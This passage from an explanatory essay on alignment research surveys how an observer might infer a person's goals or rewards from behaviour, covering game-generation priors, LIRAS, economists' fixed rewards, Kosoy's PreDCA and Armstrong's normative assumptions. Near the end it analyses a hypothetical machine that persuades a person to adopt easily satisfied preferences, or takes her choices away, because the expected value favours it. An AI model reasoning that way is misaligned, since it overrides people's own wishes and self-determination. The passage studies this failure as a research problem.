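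To generate new games, the researchers trained a scoring function to distinguish the 98 real games from about 100,000 damaged copies, made by replacing a random part of a real game's program. The function could use 89 features, including the program's size and depth. It gave the most weight to local patterns typical of real games, and also favoured actions that participants had been recorded doing and games that used everything they defined. Among the ten features that most strongly indicated a real game, the only ones measuring size or depth concerned a short or missing set-up section. The function was trained only to recognise damage, so these results do not directly test whether people prefer short goals.

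The researchers came closer to testing a simplicity prior when they generated games by applying the grammar's rules at random, using each rule as often as it occurred in the real games. This sampling resembles a simplicity prior because every additional rule multiplies a program's probability by a number no greater than 1. The resulting games scored much lower than those found by a search, but the search was guided by the same scoring function, so the comparison favoured it.

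Human ratings provide a fairer test of the search. One hundred people rated how human-like games seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Real games averaged 2.81. Generated games with the same general make-up as a real one averaged 2.67, not a statistically significant difference. Generated games of kinds that no participant had invented averaged only 2.12. Some of these combined sensible parts that did not form a coherent game, such as throwing a golf ball and placing a block.

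Davidson and colleagues suggest using such programs as a prior for inferring goals. Their later paper, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (2025), studies the goals people create in a physics game. A prior learned from bedroom games would contain a lot of information about balls and bins but none about Ana's lunch. The researchers also don't know how to write an abstract goal, such as doing well in school, as a program.

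### Priors from language models

Language models learn from a vast amount of writing by and about people, so they might supply background knowledge that researchers would otherwise have to enter by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, combine a language model with Bayesian inference. Their method, LIRAS, has four steps:

1. The language model turns a written description of the situation into a formal model of the environment, including what each action does.
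2. It writes a model of the person, listing the goals, beliefs, rewards or costs that she might have.
3. It converts pictures of the scene into a sequence of states, from which the program works out the person's actions.
4. A separate program calculates the posterior by Bayes' rule, assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational.

The language model provides the hypotheses, and the method gives them equal prior probabilities. This prior is not neutral, for the same reasons that uniform priors over rewards are not, and because any hypothesis the language model omits has zero probability.

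The researchers tested LIRAS on 235 scenes. In some, a student looked for a lunch truck without being able to see every truck. In others, an astronaut crossed different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and the task was to infer how hard each terrain was to cross and how valuable each package was. The rest used mazes with keys and gems. Some mazes looked identical but had different written rules, so the same movements could point to different gems. One rule was that a door needs two keys, and another was that one key opens every door of its colour.

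LIRAS matched human judgements substantially better than language models that answered the questions directly, including OpenAI's larger o3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model inside LIRAS, did much worse alone, and on some tasks its answers correlated negatively with people's. It also did significantly worse than LIRAS when it had the formal models but had to estimate the probabilities itself. These language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how well current ones would do without the Bayesian step.

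The method relied on considerable help from the researchers. They had to give the language model the pictures one square at a time, because it could not reliably read a whole scene. They also told it the size of the grid and the available actions, and discarded its programs until one ran from start to finish. They tried a rival method that uses text, but the language models could not describe the scenes accurately enough for it to work. Since the written instructions described each task in full, the tests do not show whether a language model could think of the right hypotheses about an unfamiliar person without such instructions.

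*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) replaces the planner with a language model, which estimates how likely a person with a given goal and belief would be to take each action. The method then selects the hypothesis with the highest total likelihood. This might help with systematic errors. People have written a great deal about temptation, so a language model may give a high probability to a salad-lover buying a treat at the bakery door, which the Boltzmann formula did not. But the planner is no longer written out explicitly, so it is hard to check which of a person's actions it treats as mistakes.

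### What does agreement establish?

Ying and colleagues say this kind of reasoning has no "ground-truth" answer, so they judge their method by how closely it matches people's answers. Most of the studies here use the same standard, as do Evans and colleagues in their work on temptation. A close match is good evidence that the model describes how people interpret behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the interpretation is correct.

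In the maze experiments, when an alien walked around a wall with a gap and then turned towards B, participants judged that it had probably wanted A or C at first and then changed its mind. The changing-goal observer model gave the same result. But Baker and colleagues had made the alien's path by choosing B as the destination and then the route around the wall, so nothing in the procedure corresponded to a change of mind.

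When there is a correct answer, a model that better matches human judgements can also be less accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' limited-planning model matched human judges better than Bayesian IRL did but was less accurate in their taxi task. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues emphasise that they are describing people's intuitive theory of how others act, and that actual behaviour may differ. They compare this theory to intuitive physics, which is wrong in many ways but good enough for everyday life.

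People may also all be wrong in the same direction because they share an assumption. For example, they may base their priors on their own preferences. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, which found that people's attitudes to political candidates influenced how they judged other voters' attitudes, even when the other person had voted differently. If everyone in a group likes sweet food, they may agree that Ana buys the treat because she prefers it, but their agreement would reflect their own tastes as well as her behaviour.

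How much this matters depends on whether Armstrong or Veedrac is right. If preferences are an interpretation that people make by human standards, as Armstrong believes, then an accurate model of human observers would capture much of what a machine needs to infer them. Someone would still have to decide which observers to copy, since the students who ranked the shocks used different rules. If there is a fact about what Ana wants, as Veedrac believes, then even a perfect copy of her neighbours' judgement could be wrong about what she wants.

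Testing the accuracy of these inferences requires people or programs whose goals are known independently. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) points to simulations with several agents, in which researchers can compare one agent's guesses about another with the truth. For people, the closest substitute is to ask them their goals first. Davidson and colleagues' participants described their games and then had a chance to play them, but only 56 of the 98 did everything their own game required. Some may have tried and failed, and others may not have bothered, since nobody paid them to play. If an observer watched the other 42 and inferred a different goal, we could call that inference wrong only by trusting the participants' own descriptions.

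## Which assumptions beyond simplicity could settle the matter?

Trusting people's descriptions of their own goals is a normative assumption. Such assumptions define what counts as wanting or as error, which behaviour cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for them to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

Normative assumptions can be about the reward function ("people rarely want to be in pain") or the planner ("people usually choose what they prefer"). Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones will be enough for an observer to learn the rest from data. The observer needs enough assumptions to rule out the degenerate pairs, but assuming too much may lead it to make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

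### Fixing some rewards in advance

Economists assume the most. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people maximise their expected reward. The analyst typically takes people's beliefs and discount factor as known and fixes the reward of one action in each state.

Suppose Ana's bicycle is new, worn or rattling, and every month she either keeps it or replaces it. If she keeps it, it goes from new to worn to rattling, and then stays that way. If she replaces it, she starts the next month with a new one. She replaces a new bicycle 5% of the time, a worn one 20% of the time and a rattling one 50% of the time.

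Three states and two actions make six unknown rewards, but the record contains only three independent probabilities. If the analyst sets the reward for replacing the bicycle to 0 in every state, three unknown rewards remain, and the three probabilities determine them.

The calculation first finds the value V of each state. In this model, the logarithm of an action's probability equals its value minus the value of the state (with β = 1). Replacing always leads to a new bicycle, so with a discount factor of 0.9,

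V(s) = 0 + 0.9 V(new) − log π(replace given s).

For a new bicycle, this becomes V(new) = 0.9 V(new) + 3.00, so V(new) is about 30.0. The same equation gives 28.6 for a worn bicycle and 27.7 for a rattling one. The rewards for keeping the bicycle then follow from

r(s, keep) = V(s) + log π(keep given s) − 0.9 V(next state).

The first row of the table shows the result. In the second row, the analyst assumes that shops give Ana something for her old bicycle, and more if it is in good condition. In the third row, every reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. Rawat and Rust used this as an example of a reward that only restates behaviour.

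| Reward for replacing (new, worn, rattling) | Reward for keeping (new, worn, rattling) | How often she would replace a bicycle that never wears |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 4.19, 3.46, 2.07 | 1.5% of months |
| 2, 1, 0 | 7.09, 6.26, 3.87 | 0.6% of months |
| −3.00, −1.61, −0.69 | −0.05, −0.22, −0.69 | 5% of months |

All three rows reproduce Ana's behaviour exactly, but they differ in what they predict she would do if a shop started selling a bicycle that stays new for ever. The third row predicts that she would repeat her old habit.

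Assuming that Ana maximises her reward rules out the indifferent planner and the planners that minimise their reward. It doesn't rule out a reward for doing what she did, since a perfect planner with that reward would act the same way. Fixing the rewards for replacement rules out that reward function and all others but one. Only the differences between the fixed values matter, because adding 3 to all of them would add 3 to every inferred reward.

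If the discount factor is also unknown, it is the seventh unknown. To find it, the analyst needs a fact that changes Ana's future rewards but not her present ones. For example, in some months she may know that her sister is giving her a new bicycle the next month. If she then puts off replacing the old one, the size of the change in her behaviour shows how much next month matters to her. But if the news also makes her fonder of the old bicycle, the analyst will get the wrong discount factor.

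Rawat and Rust (2026) see promise in combining this two-step approach, which estimates choice probabilities first and rewards second, with temporal-difference learning. This reinforcement learning method improves value estimates one step at a time, without a model of the environment. The combination would let economists handle far more states, but they would have to fix another reward by assumption for each state they add.

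### Credit for competence

A weaker assumption is that people are better than chance at getting what they want. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy accepts that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. (A utility function here plays the role of a reward function, but it can score a whole history at once.) Kosoy nevertheless argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour alone can reveal what an agent wants.

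Her proposal, originally called PreDCA, is for an AI that works out who its user is, infers that person's utility function and acts on it. The inference uses the formula

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the person's, judged by U),

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function U. A utility function gains probability for being short, and for being one that few random policies would satisfy as well as the person does. If we call the negative base-2 logarithm of the denominator "competence", each candidate has a net score, in bits, of competence minus length.

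Ana's two lunches are too few for this to work. Whether she prefers salad or treats, three of the four possible policies do at least as well as hers, so both explanations get 0.4 bits for competence.

Suppose instead that Ana makes 1,000 choices between two options and picks the worse one 100 times, losing the same amount each time. Her reward function takes 100 bits to describe, and her policy, with all its biases, takes 300. Turning the policy into a "do what you did" reward takes 10 bits, as does putting a minus sign in front of a reward function. The zero reward also takes 10 bits to describe. The table shows the scores for two ways of drawing the random policy.

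| Reward function | Length | Competence if all policies are equally likely | Net | Competence if short policies are more likely | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100 | 535 | 435 | at most 120 | at most 20 |
| Zero | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| "Do what you did" | 310 | 1,000 | 690 | 300 | −10 |
| Negative of "do what you did" | 320 | 0 | −320 | 0 | −320 |
| Negative of the true reward | 110 | 0 | −110 | about 0 | about −110 |

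Suppose all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies are equally likely. About 2⁴⁶⁵ of them make no more mistakes than Ana does, so the true reward scores 1,000 − 465 = 535 bits for competence. But under the reward "do what you did", no other policy does as well as hers, so this reward scores the full 1,000 bits, far more than the true one.

Kosoy's proposal therefore draws the random policy from a simplicity prior. Ana's 300-bit policy then has a probability of about 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the reward "do what you did" gains 300 bits for competence and loses 310 for its length. The two almost cancel for any policy, so this reward can no longer score highest just by encoding what she did.

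But the true reward also loses most of its credit. If a 20-bit planner can find the best policy for any reward function, then the planner and the reward function together form a 120-bit program that does at least as well as Ana. So her competence can't be worth more than 120 bits, and the net score can't exceed the length of the planner. The true reward wins by at most 30 bits in this example, and it would lose if some 60-bit rule of thumb did as well as she does.

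Kosoy's remedy is to count computing time as well as program length. A program that searches through every possible plan is short but may be hopelessly slow. Suppose that, with running time included, the least complex policy that does as well as Ana has a complexity of 250 bits, and her reward function still has a complexity of about 100. The true reward then scores 150. "Do what you did" stays near zero, because evaluating it means running her policy. In a discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls a later measure only a "toy model" because it ignores running time.

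Assuming competence resolves the problem of signs, which simplicity could not. The negated rewards come last in both versions because almost any policy would satisfy them better than Ana's does. This works only if people do better than chance at getting what they want. Suppose Ana buys 100 lunches, 40 salads from her desk and 60 treats at the bakery door. If every policy is equally likely, about 98% would get her at least 40 salads, but only 3% would get her at least 60 treats. If the two rewards have equally long descriptions, the formula makes a preference for treats more than 30 times as probable as a preference for salads.

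The method also reveals little about wants that are easy to satisfy. "Always order the salad" is a short, fast policy that gets Ana more salads than she gets for herself, so the method finds almost no evidence that she likes salad. If she found her way across an unfamiliar city to a particular restaurant, that would be much better evidence that she wanted to go there, because few short, fast policies would get her there.

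Competence also doesn't distinguish a reward function from a cruder one that recommends nearly the same actions. Most of what people do to be happy might score about equally well under "have the brain chemistry of a happy person" and under a fuller account of a happy life. If the first is shorter, the formula ranks it higher, although someone acting on it might give everybody drugs.

Behaviour also gives no information about outcomes that the person always avoids. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could change a utility function far from the agent's path without affecting its best policy. Kosoy agreed that one could. For example, one could set the function to zero after an action that the agent never takes. She also agreed that a conjecture in the agenda was therefore "obviously false" as stated, and suggested possible repairs.

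### Can anything be worse than nothing?

PreDCA relies on a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). The theory describes the universe from the outside, with the agent as one of the programs the universe runs. An agent's preferences are about which programs the universe runs and what they output. For technical reasons, the theory requires that running more programs never makes an outcome worse for the agent.

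This has consequences that Kosoy and Appel call strange. The destruction of everything must be the worst possible outcome, and for a selfish agent the worst outcome must be death. Adding a separate world full of suffering could never be bad overall. Most people can imagine a life or a world that is worse than nothing, but no utility function in this theory can express that preference. The preference therefore has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence about what a person wants could ever support it.

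Kosoy and Appel consider several replies to this objection. People may not think of themselves as programs in a universe, in which case the theory needs an extension to cover them. Something may be wrong with the theory. An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death over suffering might really reflect a belief about what comes afterwards. Or we could accept the theory's consequences. About a year later, Kosoy still considered the objection the strongest against the theory.

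The reply about the afterlife explains behaviour by a belief instead of a preference, and Alice's choice in the poker example below can also reflect either. The reply would correct the theory's predictions but not its advice about how to help people. A machine designed on the assumption that people only fear a bad afterlife might keep them alive in agony in order to help them.

### Other ways to assume competence

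The regret limits that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2026 are also an assumption about competence. They limit how much a person is assumed to lose compared with the best policy, while Kosoy's formula counts the policies that would do as well as the person does. A regret limit can allow for Ana's behaviour at the bakery door, where she usually does worse than chance.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered a version of resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and memory. In this version, apparent biases were good strategies in the environment where people evolved. They write that this could provide a prior over planners, but that working it out in practice seems extremely difficult. It also assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which is certainly false. A taste for sweet food may have helped Ana's ancestors survive, but that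 doesn't mean she would choose the treat on reflection.

### The preferences of a physical system

All these methods start from a list of states and actions, with somebody having already decided where the person ends and the world begins. In 2016 the researcher Caspar Oesterheld tried to define preferences for a system given only its physics. His model worlds were cellular automata, grids of cells in which a fixed rule updates every cell according to its neighbours. A person in such a world would be a pattern of cells. As *Measuring Goal-Directedness* explains, Oesterheld combined Dennett's intentional stance with Bayes' theorem:

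P(U given the system) ∝ P(the system given U) × P(U).

P(U) is a prior over utility functions, which could be a simplicity prior. P(the system given U) is the probability that something with utility function U would look and behave like the system. The result is a distribution over utility functions, so an observer can average over them, as in Bayesian IRL, instead of picking one.

Oesterheld did not commit to a particular model of behaviour, and the answer depends heavily on which one the observer uses. One possible model, applied here to Ana's 1,000 choices again, is that anyone pursuing any goal makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, at random. The table gives the total bits for each explanation under two priors. The first weights an ℓ-bit utility function by 2^(−ℓ) and the second by 2^(−2ℓ), the example that Orseau and colleagues used for agents.

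| Utility function | Bits for her choices | Total with 2^(−ℓ) | Total with 2^(−2ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 469 | 569 | 669 |
| "Do what you did" | 152 | 462 | 772 |
| Negative of the true one | 3,005 | 3,115 | 3,225 |

Assuming that people are right 90% of the time rules out the negated utility function under both priors, but the order of the other two explanations depends on the prior. Under the first prior, "do what you did" is better than the true utility function by 107 bits, because Ana's mistakes follow a pattern that her 300-bit policy captures and the random-error model doesn't. Under the second, which doubles the penalty on length, the true utility function is better by 103 bits. Neither penalty can be justified without already favouring one answer.

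A more accurate model of her mistakes would be a better solution. If the observer knew her biases, the true utility function would predict her choices nearly perfectly, and the observer would choose it under either prior. But the observer would first have to learn the biases, which Shah and colleagues could do only by starting from known rewards or a nearly rational planner.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* supplies the kind of concrete model that Oesterheld left out. It measures how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it optimises a given utility function. Someone must still choose which utility functions to test, because a reward for doing exactly what the system did would predict those choices perfectly.

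Starting from physics also makes it harder to say whose preferences the observer is inferring. Ana's shopping list affects what she buys, and so does the app that reminds her to have lunch. An observer who counts her phone as part of Ana will see a different policy from one who counts only her body, and may infer a different utility function.

### Two ways to play the same hand

The discussion so far assumes that an observer sees only what a person does. The theorem doesn't apply if the observer can also see how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a hand of poker.

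Alice holds two kings. The shared cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is very unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explanations predict the same move, and under each she is acting rationally given her beliefs.

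Her method of deciding could tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs:

- The first estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards, and calls if the chance is above one half.
- The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and calls if the chance is below one half.

Someone running the first program seems to want money, while someone running the second seems to want Bob to win. In practice, we could also watch Alice play a hand after she has seen Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that even in a case like that, we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour.

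Interpreting the programs also requires assumptions. Both contain a variable labelled as the probability that Alice wins, and the interpretation is correct only if the variable means what its label suggests. The question of what connects a symbol inside a system to something in the world is called the symbol-grounding problem. If the variable in the second program is instead Alice's estimate of Bob's chance of winning, then she calls when she thinks he will probably lose. The same code would then describe someone who wants Bob's money and takes his confidence for a bluff.

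An observer could try to work out what the variable represents by recording it over thousands of hands. If it is usually high when Alice has the better cards, it probably represents her chance of winning. This is a reasonable test for a belief, because the observer can check the cards. In a brain, though, nobody has labelled the variables, so the observer would first have to find them.

Even correctly labelled code doesn't settle what Alice wants. If a programmer typed "below one half" instead of "above one half" by mistake, a program whose goal is money would play as though its goal were for Bob to win. To call the comparison a preference rather than an error, an observer must assume that people's decision procedures mostly work in their favour. Looking inside the person can rule out many explanations, but the observer still needs a normative assumption.

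### What people imagine and what they say

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong tries to build a utility function from evidence of this kind. He starts with people's mental models of the world. When Ana sits at her desk and imagines tomorrow's lunch, she may picture herself eating a salad and feeling pleased, or eating a treat and regretting it. Armstrong treats this comparison as a small piece of her preferences. What she says she wants provides more pieces, and the observer combines them all into one utility function.

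The central assumption is that the judgements a person makes within her own models count as evidence of what she wants. This rules out the zero reward, because Ana judges some outcomes better than others. It also rules out the negated rewards, provided the observer can tell her approval from her disapproval.

That condition is the symbol-grounding problem again. An observer needs assumptions to interpret data from the senses and the brain, just as they do to interpret what people say about themselves. Armstrong's agenda is meant to make those assumptions explicit.

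For example, an observer might assume that people are usually honest about their tastes when they have nothing to gain by lying. Ana's remark that she regrets the treat would then count against "do what you did". A person who exaggerates her regret to seem disciplined would mislead this observer, who would need another rule. The list of rules could become long, but each rule could apply to millions of people, so a few pages of them would add very little to the description of each person.

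Combining Ana's comparisons is a separate difficulty. She prefers the salad when she imagines it at her desk, but prefers the treat when she imagines it at the bakery door. Both comparisons come from her own models, so both count under the central assumption. The observer could give more weight to the judgement she makes calmly, or to the one she would endorse after hearing about the other. Ana may have views about this, but those can also change with her mood and how somebody asks the question.

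Language models, such as the one Ying and colleagues used in 2025, probably already contain many of the rules that Armstrong would otherwise have to state. But nobody has written them down as rules, which makes them harder to examine and dispute.

### When the observer can change the person

An observer that acts on its conclusions may also influence the person it is trying to understand. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

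In their model, a machine can either leave a person alone or replace her policy with one that pursues a new reward function. Afterwards, at least two explanations fit everything she does, so her behaviour can't show which is correct. She may be rational and want different things in the two situations, or she may want the same things as before but have been overridden by the machine.

A small amount of doubt can be enough to make manipulation look worthwhile. Suppose Ana's life, if the machine leaves her alone, is worth 10 units by her present standards. The machine could persuade her to want something so easy to provide that her life would be worth 1,000 units by her new standards and nothing by her old ones. If it gives a probability of 2% to the hypothesis that her new standards would count, the expected value of persuading her is

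0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 20.

The machine persuades her, although it assigns a 98% probability to this ruining her life. A simplicity prior that penalised the more complicated account of what she wants would help only if the penalty were larger than the gain from persuading her, and the machine can search for new standards that are even easier to satisfy.

Even a machine that is certain of Ana's present reward function has a reason to interfere. If she loses 0.4 units every time she buys a treat, the machine can increase her reward by making the decision for her. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control from anyone irrational, and they acknowledge that their model doesn't yet include self-determination. An observer could add it as another normative assumption by giving Ana a reward for making her own choices, but couldn't tell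 from her behaviour how large that reward should be.

PreDCA handles the first problem by inferring the utility function of the user as she was before the machine existed, so nothing the machine does later can change its target. The drawback is that Ana's own changes of mind can't change it either. If she comes to love opera at 50, the machine will account for this only if her younger self already wanted it to follow her later tastes.

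### Does a person have one reward function?

Every proposal here involves inferring a single reward or utility function, or a distribution over several candidates. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes both that people's behaviour is well described as approximately maximising a utility function and that maximising expected utility is the right standard for rational choice. If the paper is right, a reward function is the wrong kind of model to fit to behaviour, however good the prior.

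In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy discusses a similar objection, that experiments in behavioural economics show that people have no utility function, and finds it deeply unconvincing. She gives some weight to the theorems that derive expected utility from simple principles of consistent choice, but more to the fields built on the idea, including game theory, control theory and reinforcement learning. In her view, a rich and useful theory is evidence that its assumptions are on the right track.

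The success of those fields is good evidence that utility functions help describe and design agents. It is weaker evidence about Ana, since a control engineer chooses the utility function rather than having to discover it. Economists' models predict many human choices well, but so could a model that gives Ana one reward function at her desk and another at the bakery door. That model would take longer to describe, so a preference for simplicity would count against it even if it were true.
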